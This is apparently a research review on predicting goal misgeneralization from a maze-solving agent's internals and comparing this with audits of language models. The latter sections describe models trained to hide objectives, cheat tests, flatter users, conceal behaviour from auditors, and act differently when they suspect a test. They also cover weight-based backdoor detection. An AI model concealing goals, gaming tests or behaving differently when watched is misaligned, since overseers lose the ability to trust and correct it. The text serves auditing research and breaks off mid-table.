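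Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the vector (α = +1) had almost no effect, which suggests that it doesn't represent how much the mouse wants cheese, since adding it should then have made the mouse more likely to turn towards the cheese. Grietzer suggested that the vector instead affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place, so that subtracting it hides the cheese, while adding it only signals cheese that the network has already detected.

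The other results mostly support this. A vector from one maze also works in another maze if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position, but fails if it is elsewhere. In some mazes, the mouse moves almost exactly as it would without cheese after the subtraction, though in at least one its moves differ. Random numbers of similar size don't have this effect, but they made the policy somewhat incoherent, so they are a rather crude control. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) uses a cleaner control. It steered a navigation model towards reasoning in text before acting, which the model did only 3% of the time in visually unfamiliar scenes. At the highest strength, the rate was 100% with the steering vector and 1.6% with a random vector.

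Turner later built a vector for the corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when it could get closer to the corner of the game grid, which small mazes don't reach. Turner therefore edited a maze m to open a path to that corner, which gives a second maze m⁺, and took the difference:

v_top-right = A(m⁺, c, s₀) − A(m, c, s₀)

Adding this vector makes the mouse more likely to go to the top right. In one maze, the mouse normally settles short of the corner but went all the way there with the vector added. Subtracting the vector has basically no effect, whereas the cheese vector shows the opposite pattern. The order of the two mazes in the formula determines which operation counts as adding. The paper by Mini and colleagues prints them in reverse order, with no cheese in the edited maze, but its appendix agrees with Turner's version.

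Nobody has explained why each vector works in only one direction. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that adding the top-right vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower the priority, but it doesn't. Perhaps the pull towards the corner has several sources, and the vector strengthens one but cannot cancel the others. An auditor who only subtracted the top-right vector could have wrongly concluded that the mouse was not drawn to the corner, and one who only added the cheese vector could have wrongly concluded that cheese did not influence its choices.

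An auditor allowed to edit the images could compute both vectors from training mazes, erasing the cheese for the cheese vector and opening a wall for the top-right vector. But the idea for the top-right vector came from watching the mouse in many mazes, and an auditor who had only seen it reach the cheese would have had less reason to try it. The results would also have been hard to turn into a forecast. They show that someone can push the mouse towards the corner or stop it responding to cheese, but they don't show what it does when left alone.

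Turner made one advance prediction with the cheese vector. Before seeing any results from the networks with other region sizes, he recorded an 80% probability that subtracting the vector would visibly work in at least 7 of the other 14. It worked in nearly all of them, though the n=2 result was ambiguous because that agent so rarely goes towards the cheese. At n=1, the vector made no difference because the unmodified agent never goes out of its way for cheese. In the n=6 network, adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in the maze he showed, so addition doesn't fail in every network. The prediction was a fair test of the technique, but it was about the effect of an intervention rather than where an unmodified mouse would go.

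If an auditor builds a vector by comparing runs instead of images, the vector may not change the agent's choices. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained an agent without memory in a small grid where an upper and a lower route lead to the same goal. They tried to steer it using the difference between its average activations on runs along each route. This failed. The agent took the upper route 43% of the time before steering and 41% after. At the square where the routes split, the agent sees the same image whichever way it is about to go, so its activations are the same and their difference is zero. Any difference in the averages comes from squares the agent reaches after it has chosen.

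The mouse has no memory either. Comparing runs that ended at the cheese with runs that ended at the corner of the same maze would therefore reveal nothing about the choice at the decision square. Poupart and colleagues solved the steering problem by calculating how a small change in h would alter the probability of each action:

v = E[(G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)]

Here o is the observation, a is the action taken, G scores how well the rest of the run fits the desired route, and b is a baseline score. Adding this vector raised use of the upper route to 82%. An auditor could calculate the same gradient for the mouse in training mazes. The gradient would show which activations to change to make the mouse turn left, but the calculation starts from a route the researcher chose, so it doesn't reveal which route the mouse prefers.

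Steering can also be useful when it isn't used for prediction. In real-world trials of the navigation model, an operator let it run unmodified and switched on the steering vector only after seeing it fail.

### The channel for going up

Jan Betley's *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* looks for the cause of the n=5 agent's failures much closer to the output, in the last convolutional layer. Channel 121 has the same role for upward moves as channel 73 has for moves to the right, and the results for decision squares where its total was above 30 are almost the same.

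In the training mazes, the cheese lay upward 99.5% of the time, and the mouse's most likely move was nearly always up. In the moved-cheese mazes, its most likely move was still up 95% of the time, toward the cheese in 34.7% of mazes and toward the corner in 60.4%. Betley interprets this to mean that the final layers turn a high total into a higher probability of moving up in both kinds of maze, but that the channel stops tracking the cheese when the cheese is far from its usual place.

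To test whether the channel causes the upward moves, Betley put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares and compared the normal agent with one whose channel 121 was always set to zero. Going up is seldom useful in these mazes, so removing the channel should help if it causes upward moves. The share of runs that reached the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. Only the edited agent reached the cheese in 15.7% of the mazes, and only the normal one did in 3.5%. Randomness in individual runs is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

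This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upward, but weaker evidence that it has anything to do with the corner as a goal, because weakening any tendency to go up should help when the cheese is at the bottom. Zeroing channel 73 would be a useful comparison. If these channels only produce moves, zeroing it should make the mouse worse at reaching cheese in the bottom-right corner. Betley doesn't report such a test. Zeroing makes sense for channel 121, which is often close to zero anyway, but channel 7 in the same layer stays between about 20 and 55, so setting it to zero creates a state the network never normally enters.

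An auditor with only training mazes could have found channel 121 and shown that it makes the mouse go up, but would have had difficulty labelling it. The paths to the cheese and to the corner are the same from the start to the decision square, so "up to the cheese" and "up to the corner" fit the activations there equally well. At n=1, no square in any training maze separates the two labels. At n=5, the decision squares do, but they favour "up to the cheese", which is the wrong label for most of the moved-cheese mazes. Zeroing the channel in training mazes wouldn't have corrected this, because the mouse should go up less often under either label. To learn what activates the channel, the auditor has to change something in the image.

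### Erasing the cheese from training mazes

The simplest change is to erase the cheese and see whether the mouse still heads for the corner. The auditor would take ordinary training mazes, draw them again with bare floor where the cheese was, and let the mouse run for a fixed number of steps. Three kinds of agent are worth distinguishing:

| What the agent does | Cheese erased | Cheese moved |
|---|---|---|
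| Always goes to the corner | Corner | Corner |
| Follows the cheese and has no other destination | Stops or wanders | Cheese |
| Follows the cheese if there is any, otherwise goes to the corner | Corner | Cheese |

If the mouse stops or wanders, it probably needs the cheese to find its way, and the auditor should expect it to follow cheese that has moved. If it runs to the corner, it could still be the first or third kind.

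Seeing the mouse run to the corner in an erased maze may barely help the auditor predict whether it will follow moved cheese. Suppose the auditor starts by giving each kind of agent a probability of one third, which implies a 67% chance that the mouse will follow moved cheese. Suppose also that the first and third kinds run to the corner in 95% of erased mazes and the second kind does so in 10%. After the mouse runs to the corner in one such maze, the probabilities become 47.5%, 5% and 47.5%, and the chance that it will follow moved cheese falls only to about 53%. Seeing the same result in more mazes would bring that chance closer to 50%, but not below it.

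Mini and colleagues in effect ran this test on the n=5 agent, though for another purpose and after the failure was known. They measured the channel 55 edit in 100 mazes without cheese and ran the unmodified network in the same mazes for comparison. The unmodified network's path probabilities were generally lower for squares further from the path to the top-right corner. An image without cheese contains no trace of where the cheese used to be, so it doesn't matter that these weren't training mazes. An auditor who ran the test on this agent would have seen it head for the top right and might have forecast that it would ignore moved cheese, but that forecast would have been wrong in most mazes that force a choice between the cheese and the corner.

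The n=1 agent would presumably also go to the corner, and the same forecast would have been right for it. No one appears to have published such a run of the n=1 agent, or a forecast for either agent based on erasing the cheese. Using the test to predict behavior in advance is still a proposal.

In CoinRun, an agent can bump into a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than that. A coin can therefore slightly influence an agent that would run to its usual destination without one, so this influence alone doesn't show that the coin is the agent's goal.

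The auditor could also make the opposite mistake and take the n=1 agent for a cheese-follower, because it might wander only because a maze without cheese is unfamiliar. Erasing another object of similar size would be a useful control, but these mazes contain only walls, floor, the mouse and the cheese. In very small mazes, a wandering mouse often ends up in the corner by chance, so the auditor should use large mazes and compare how often the mouse reaches the top right with how often it reaches other dead ends equally far away.

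Measuring channel 121's activations during the same runs would help test the label "up to the cheese". If the channel's total is still high in mazes with the cheese erased wherever the path to the corner leads up, the cheese can't be what activates it there. That result would have cast doubt on the label even without tests in which the cheese was moved. It would not show which signal determines the agent's choice when the cheese is present and lies in another direction.

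To find that out, the auditor has to give the network evidence of cheese away from the corner, which is possible because the training mazes come in different sizes. Counting from zero, the top-right corner of a 13 by 13 maze is at column 18 and row 18 of the game grid. In a 25 by 25 maze, that position is an open square six columns and six rows short of the corner. The auditor could compute a cheese vector from the small maze, with and without its cheese, and add it to the activations for a large maze whose own cheese has been erased. If the mouse turns off towards the square at column 18 and row 18, it is the third kind of agent. If it carries on to the corner, it is more likely the first.

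This would work even for the n=1 agent, since both mazes come from its training set and the auditor only erases cheese. Subtracting the activations from the erased version should also remove most of the information about the small maze's corner, which a plain swap of channels would carry over. The method is untested. Mini and colleagues showed that cheese vectors transfer between mazes when subtracted, but adding one to a maze without cheese is a different operation. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the mouse might carry on to the corner only because the added signal was too weak or too distorted to follow.

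## Reading the weights and the training checkpoints

Besides the activations, an auditor can examine the weights and perhaps checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training. The weights may show where the network stores a preference for the corner, and the checkpoints may show how that preference developed.

### Where a preference for the corner could sit

A convolutional layer seems a poor place to store a preference for one corner. If K is a 3 by 3 filter, b is its bias (a constant added to the result) and x is the grid it reads, its output at position p is

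y(p) = b + Σ_d K(d) x(p + d)

where d runs over the nine offsets from p. K does not depend on p, so the same pattern gets the same output anywhere.

This stops being true at the border of the image, where some of the nine positions don't exist. Networks of this kind usually fill the missing positions with zeros, which is called padding. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes a network much like the mouse's in which every convolution adds one ring of zeros. With this padding, a filter of nine ones applied to a grid of ones outputs 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. Later layers can pass this difference inwards, so a channel in the middle of the network may depend on how far a position is from the border.

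In the mouse's game, padding marks the corner of the image, which is the corner of the maze only in the largest mazes. In smaller mazes, the network would have to recognize the corner from the walls around it. Padding could explain Grietzer's observation that the mouse is drawn more strongly to the top right when it can get closer to the corner of the game grid, but nobody appears to have checked.

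The linear layer after the flatten step can treat positions differently without any help from the border. Each of its outputs is a weighted sum

h_j = b_j + Σ_c Σ_p W_jcp x_c(p)

with a separate weight for every channel c and position p. In the network that Elliott and colleagues used, earlier layers shrink a 13 by 13 grid to 2 by 2 by this point, so the linear layer has one weight per channel for each quarter of the grid. A network can use such weights to respond to cheese in one place and ignore it in another.

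Separate weights also allow a test that nobody appears to have tried on the mouse. The gradient for W_jcp is proportional to x_c(p), so if channel c is active only where there is cheese, and cheese never appears at p during training, that weight keeps its random starting value. An auditor could look for these unchanged weights to find the places where the network had no chance to learn a response to cheese.

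A language model has used this kind of clue on much smaller networks. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of game-playing agents as text and asked which task each agent had learned. To disguise the tasks, Kundu had added inputs that were always zero. In one attempt, Claude reasoned that the weights for these inputs should still have the pattern of their random initialization. It then counted six inputs in use and correctly named the task. This would be harder with the mouse, because its channels probably mix cheese with walls and floor, and few of their activations would stay at exactly zero throughout training.

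The simplest place to store a preference is the bias of the policy head, which raises or lowers an action's score regardless of the image. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, Claude noticed that every upward action had a positive bias, and it named the game correctly in all five attempts. The n=1 mouse could well have positive biases for "up" and "right", but the same biases would help a mouse that follows the cheese, because in training the mouse always starts at the bottom left and finishes at the top right.

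Position-dependent weights are ambiguous too. A mouse that follows cheese has to compare the cheese's position with its own, so its linear layer also needs to treat positions differently. Even for a channel with a known effect, such as channel 121, these weights would show only that it raises the score for going up, not what activates it.

### How complexity grows during training

Elliott and colleagues use checkpoints to study how an agent arrives at its final policy. At each checkpoint they estimate the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set for the agent to perform as well as it does. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose regret is within ε of the current value shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

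Suppose a model has two weights and its regret is w₁² + w₂². The settings with regret below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the regret is just w₁², the second weight has no effect, the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is 1/2. Making ε a hundred times smaller cuts the area to a hundredth in the first case but only to a tenth in the second. A policy with a low λ is simple in the sense that many settings of the weights work about equally well.

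The coefficient matters because of a result about an idealized learner that keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it after each episode. After n episodes, the free energy of a region U around a locally best setting w₀ is approximately

F_n(U) = n G_n(w₀) + λ(U) log n

where G_n is the regret estimated from those episodes. The learner puts most of its probability where the free energy is lowest. It therefore trades regret against complexity, and regret counts for more as n grows.

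If the simpler of two policies has a regret higher by δG and a coefficient lower by δλ, the learner prefers it until n / log n reaches δλ / δG, where n is the number of episodes. With a regret gap of 0.1 and a coefficient gap of 200, the learner switches to the other policy after about 20,000 episodes. When the cheese is always in the corner during training, following the cheese and heading for the corner earn the same reward, so δG is zero and the switch never happens. If corner-seeking is the simpler policy, more training strengthens the preference for it.

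Real training adjusts one set of weights step by step, and Elliott and colleagues say its exact relationship to the idealized learner is still an open question. They therefore use the theory to make predictions, chiefly that training should move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

They tested this in an open room of 11 by 11 squares, with no inner walls. The mouse started in a random square. The cheese was in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and in a random square otherwise. The room has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the exact regret of every checkpoint. For their main measurements they trained 25 agents with α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, and most of these agents passed through three phases:

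| What the agent does | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on a shortest path there | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

As predicted, regret fell sharply at each transition while the coefficient rose. In the middle phase, the agent pursued a proxy goal, though it later learned the intended one. If training had stopped in that phase, the mouse would have ignored most cheese that was off its route to the corner.

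The phases depend on the training settings. With a discount factor of 0.99 and α of 0.6 or 0.7, agents skipped the middle phase. Where it occurred, Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of training steps between the first two phases to within about 9% with the formula −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1h, where h is 1 divided by (1 − the discount factor). They fitted and checked the formula on the same runs, so this was not a test on new runs, but it shows how much a forecaster might learn about the timing without looking inside the network.

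Estimating the coefficient takes much more work. Starting from a checkpoint, the researchers repeatedly nudged the weights with a mixture of training steps and random noise, while pulling them back towards the checkpoint. They averaged the rise in regret along the way and multiplied it by 1,000. A coefficient of 28 therefore means that regret rose by about 0.03 on average, and 329 means about 0.33, on a scale where the reward for an episode is at most 1. Each estimate used five runs of 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step, or 144 million episodes in all, far more than are needed to test where the mouse goes when the cheese is moved.

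The coefficient is worth the extra work only if it reveals something that regret doesn't, and to some extent it does. In the last phase, the coefficient gradually fell while the policy and its regret hardly changed, which suggests that training was simplifying the representation of the same behaviour. Elliott and colleagues also checked whether the coefficient was just regret on another scale. If it were, the averages for the three phases would lie on a straight line, but a statistical test on 23 agents rejected this (p = 0.0001). The overall size of the weights, which is easier to compute, rose steadily and did not show the phases.

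In an appendix, Elliott and colleagues report a result more relevant to the auditor. They estimated the coefficient again using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. An agent that heads for the corner and one that goes to the cheese both have zero regret there, so the auditor can't detect a change from one to the other from rewards. The coefficient still often spiked or changed direction when the policy changed, because the weights around the two policies respond differently to small changes even though the policies do equally well.

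An auditor limited to training mazes could have made this measurement and seen that something inside the network had changed, but it would have been hard to use as a forecast. The estimates varied much more than before, both within a phase and between agents. The researchers also knew where to look for spikes, because they had already identified the phases from the agents' behaviour with the cheese in every possible square. They don't report how often a spike appeared without a change in policy, which an auditor would need to know. These agents changed their policy because most of their training episodes placed the cheese at random. If the cheese is always in the corner, as it is for the n=1 mouse, nothing in the reward pushes the agent out of the middle phase.

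The coefficient also does not identify a goal, because it is a single number and its ranges for different policies overlap. A coefficient of 200, for example, is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for corner-seeking policies and about 1.5 below the average for cheese-seeking ones. To interpret it, the auditor would need to compare it with the coefficients of agents of the same type whose goals were already known. Elliott and colleagues suggest repeating the work in mazes with walls, where changes in the coefficient might reveal changes in behaviour outside the training distribution, but they have not tried this.

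### Policies built to be readable

The auditor's task would be much easier if the policy were a short list of rules. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) trains agents whose policy is a decision tree. Each node checks one feature of the observation to choose the left or right branch, and the leaf at the end gives the action. The method, SYMPOL, trains the tree with PPO, the same algorithm used to train the mouse.

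PPO needs gradients, and a yes-or-no split has no useful gradient. SYMPOL computes a smooth value for each split and rounds it to 0 or 1 when the agent acts, but ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient. The tree is therefore a proper decision tree throughout training, so people can read the exact rules the agent follows.

Marton and colleagues used SYMPOL to train an agent on DistShift, a small grid game in which the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal square. The goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava never moves. The agent learned to solve the game reliably. The researchers then read its tree, which checks the contents of individual squares in a 3 by 3 view around the agent. They found that the agent had learned to avoid lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall. The rules they describe do not use the goal's position.

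They then moved the goal and the lava to random positions, and the agent got stuck. Neural networks trained on the same game failed in the same way, but nothing as easy to read as the tree's rules would have let anyone predict their failure. When the researchers retrained the tree with random positions, it learned rules for recognizing the goal and walking into it, and it solved the randomized game.

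If no node in a decision tree checks for the goal, moving the goal can't directly change what the agent does. Failing to find the goal with a probe on an agent's activations doesn't rule out such an effect.

Still, this was not a blind prediction. DistShift was designed to test for misgeneralization, so the researchers knew what kind of fault to expect, and they don't report a forecast recorded before the test. Unlike the mouse, which runs competently to the wrong place, this agent follows a fixed rule until the rule stops working. Langosco and colleagues would probably class it as a device with no goal. Reading the tree showed that the agent would fail, which is easier to predict than what else it would pursue.

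Readable policies also cost some capability, though the loss depends heavily on the task:

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 500 |
| Pendulum (swinging up a pendulum) | −323 | −191 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | −57 | 241 |
| DistShift | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| LavaGap, 7 by 7 (crossing a gap in lava) | 0.953 | 0.760 |

These are average rewards, and higher is better. The trees do well in grid games, where each feature is something like "lava in the square ahead", but much worse at landing a spacecraft, which depends on several continuous quantities at once.

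Scale is a bigger problem. After pruning, the trees have about 50 nodes on average, which a person can read in a few minutes. But the mouse's input image contains 12,288 colour values, and each node could check only whether one of them was above some threshold. A tree that navigated mazes this way would probably be enormous. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, lists images and text among the areas where tree-based models face significant limitations. The tree could instead take the positions of the mouse, the cheese and the walls as input, but then the auditor would be inspecting a different agent.

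Another option is to train a neural network, then fit a tree to its behaviour. Marton and colleagues found that this often loses a lot of performance. On Pendulum, small trees fitted to neural networks scored −1251, compared with −191 for the networks themselves. For the n=1 mouse, a cheese-following tree and a corner-seeking tree would fit its moves in training mazes equally well, so even a perfect fit would not be enough to identify its goal.

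### Learning to recognize behaviour from weights

If nobody can read a network's weights directly, a second program might learn to. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) sets out the usual recipe, which the paper calls meta neural analysis:

1. Train many networks, some with a certain property and some without it.
2. Turn each network's weights or outputs into a list of features.
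3. Train a classifier to predict the property from the features.
4. Apply the classifier to a new network.

Classifiers trained on networks' weights can detect planted faults. *MLDS* (2021) trained classifiers on the weights of 800 normal networks and 800 networks with a backdoor, and validated them on 200 of each. The classifiers separated the two groups with high accuracy for four of the five tasks that the networks had learned.

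Moulin and Elbers (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They trained agents on CoinRun and on a maze-like grid game, then measured each agent's average reward on levels it had never seen. One predictor of this reward treated the agent's weights as an image, and the other used summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest weight. In the grid game, predictions from the image method had a correlation of 0.94 with the true scores, and those from the statistics had a correlation of 0.89. In CoinRun the correlations were 0.42 and 0.57, so the better method accounted for only about a third of the variation.

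These predictors estimate how much reward an agent will earn on new levels, but not which goal it pursues. The new CoinRun levels still had the coin in its usual place, so an agent that runs to the right and one that seeks the coin could get the same score. The agents also trained for only 150,000 steps on 20 levels, and some probably just played better than others. Moulin and Elbers don't compare their predictors with a forecast based on training scores, which might have done as well.

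Much of the research in this area tries to recover training settings or test performance, as Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. No one appears to have published a classifier that predicts which of two goals an agent will pursue. Building one for the mouse would require a large set of matched agents, like those needed for a blinded test. Moulin and Elbers trained 3,000 CoinRun agents. Training that many mice for the usual 200 million steps each would take 600 billion steps, although a smaller network in a simpler maze would need less compute.

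A general-purpose language model doesn't need such a collection of networks, but its prior knowledge can shape its answers. Kundu's study included agents trained on four Atari games, with the console's 128 bytes of memory as input. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, without a list of candidates. It found the bytes with the largest weights, then often recalled from published descriptions what those bytes stored, such as the position of the ball. The same shortcut wouldn't work on the mouse's weights, because no single input holds the position of the cheese.

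When it had less information, Claude tended to give the most familiar answer. Kundu disguised four simple control tasks by giving all the networks 8 inputs and 4 outputs, the same as LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. It also answered "English" in all 15 attempts to identify a language model's training text, although 10 were on models trained on Python code or on Japanese in Roman letters. A model asked about a maze network might similarly answer "it goes to the corner" because it has read about the mouse. Kundu included ten untrained networks as a control, and Claude recognized all of them. A test on the mouse would also need networks that do follow the cheese.

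One of Kundu's experiments comes closer to reading a goal. It used three pairs of small language models. One model in each pair had been trained to give correct answers, and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Given only the weights, Claude correctly picked out the model trained to repeat the user's answer in all six attempts, two for each pair. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had failed all four attempts in the earlier study that Kundu was replicating. Guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight. Claude also knew which behaviour to look for and that exactly one model in each pair had it. When Kundu checked the parts of the network that Claude had named as the source of the difference, none passed a test specified in advance.

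## Judging what the maze result shows about audits of real systems

Suppose auditors who had seen only training mazes correctly forecast that the n=1 mouse would run past its cheese to the corner. To conclude that inspection could warn of the same failure in a large language model, one would need an argument with three steps:

1. Auditors can predict goal misgeneralization in mazes from a network's internals.
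2. Whatever lets them do so in mazes is also available for language models.
3. The resulting forecasts are accurate enough to act on.

The first step is unresolved, since nobody appears to have run a blinded test on maze agents. There is more evidence on the other two steps, because researchers have audited many language models.

### What the auditor knows in a maze

In a maze, the auditor knows the intended goal, and anyone can see whether the mouse reached the cheese. Developers want a language model to behave well in conversations about almost anything, and people can disagree about whether a particular answer meets that goal. Some narrow cases are more like the maze. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to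 aim for that position, much as the mouse aims for the corner. An auditor of that model would know the intended goal, the obvious proxy goal and the change to test, so the model would suit a blinded test about as well as the mouse does.

The proxy goal is usually much harder to guess than it is in the maze. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent then questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses at its behaviour. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. In one of these models, a sparse autoencoder turned up features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That was a good clue,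 but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. An auditor who sees a channel in the mouse's network respond to the top-right corner has far fewer hypotheses to choose from.

The maze auditor also knows that the cheese will move. With a language model, the situation that exposes the fault may be one that nobody has thought of. Some of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or change activations helped the agent discover this. The agent succeeded with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

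The features that matter for the mouse are easy to list (cheese, corner, walls and its own position), and the channels keep the layout of the maze. A language model's activations aren't laid out this way, and Arghal and colleagues could recover only a blurred map from them, even on a simple grid.

Finally, the mouse has no reason to hide anything and no way to tell that a maze is a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports signs in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that it suspected a test. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion in its text. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in use, so a good test result is weaker evidence than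 it would be for the mouse.

Training a model not to confess can also make inspecting its internals less useful. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models this way. On the models with the more effective version of this training, auditing agents with tools for reading or changing activations did three to four percentage points worse on average than agents that could only chat.

### Where language models are easier to audit

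Language models are also easier to study in some ways, most importantly because another language model can describe their activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with a natural language autoencoder, made of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation vector h and writes a short text z. The second reads only the text and tries to reconstruct the vector as ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has to contain information about h. The trained autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

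A text description might include something the auditor had not considered, whereas a probe detects only what the auditor thought to look for.

The descriptions are not reliable in detail, though. They often include false statements about the text the model was reading, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentioned. Statements are more often true when they concern general themes rather than specifics, or when they recur at several positions in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims they could check against the text, and nobody can check a claim about what the model believes that way.

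Language models can also read about a situation without being in it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of the features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that a feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to insecure code and to abstract discussion of vulnerabilities. An auditor might therefore find a feature related to a dangerous situation by using text that discusses it. This wouldn't work for the n=1 mouse, which can encounter cheese in another corner only through an image of it.

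An auditor can also ask a language model why it did something, search its training data, or compare it with an earlier version. These options make it harder to argue that a method that fails on mazes must also fail on language models.

### Finding an objective that researchers planted

The best-known blind audit of a language model is the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The researchers planted a hidden objective in a model in two stages. First, they trained it on documents about an invented academic paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The biases included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell users to see a doctor. In the second stage, they taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal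 that it was doing so.

Human teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found it. This is evidence that people can identify a hidden objective. But training had already instilled that objective and the model was already acting on it, whereas an auditor of the n=1 mouse has no misbehaviour to examine.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an AI agent as the auditor. They planted the same objective in Claude Haiku 3.5 and chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it did not know about the original game. The agent won if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models. With the natural language autoencoder, the agent could win without access to training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably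 help. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the descriptions of the model's activations then mentioned known biases of reward models.

The auditor was blind, but the researchers leaked information through their choice of layer. They trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same kind of model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth the researchers used for their other evaluations, often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who started with the deeper layer might well have failed.

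The agent with the autoencoder also found no more of the model's individual habits than agents without it, but it was better at explaining the ones it found. The agent was not asked to forecast whether the model would also act on the five biases it was never taught to act on. That forecast would have tested the agent's foresight, because an auditor who understood the model's objective could have made it.

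Comparing a model with its earlier version makes a planted objective much easier to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method called the Activation Difference Lens. It applies to models that have been fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller set of data. They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five positions:

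δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

They then translated δ into words and added δ to the model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the results were full of cooking terms.

The test used 33 models with planted facts, preferences or habits. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 had to describe each model's fine-tuning objective without any hint about its subject. With the lens and five questions to the models, it got the broad objective right for 91% of them. The best agent without the lens managed 39%, even with 50 questions. An agent with the lens can therefore recover a past training objective very well, but the agents did not predict how the models would behave in new situations.

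Minder and colleagues warn that these test models may be unrealistic. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting that arises because all the fine-tuning examples share one subject. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, a grade that roughly means the agent found the broad subject. Ordinary training for conversation left little or no trace. The n=1 mouse's training is narrow in a similar sense, but an auditor has no sensible earlier version of the mouse to subtract.

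Later work suggests that an audit's success can depend on how a model learned the behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used different methods to train models to show the same harmless quirks equally often. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using these oracles found the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly on it, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the success rate in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The strongest results generally required a reference model for comparison, which many real systems lack.

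The mouse acquired its goal in a more realistic way than most of these language models did, because the goal of reaching the corner emerged from ordinary training rather than being planted. The mouse doesn't represent the size and variety of a language model well, but it is a good example of how an unintended goal can arise.

Audits of real language models also deal with faults that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model used it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. Their guess about the training data was correct, but they did not predict the behaviour itself, which they already knew about.

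### Predicting what a language model will do

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked an AI auditor to predict models' behaviour rather than name an objective. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a planted rule that used one to four of those pieces. The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and, in some runs, the output of one tool for inspecting the model's internals. It then worked out a rule and predicted the model's other 90 decisions.

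Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully when asked, some to give a false explanation and some to give none.

| What the agent had besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
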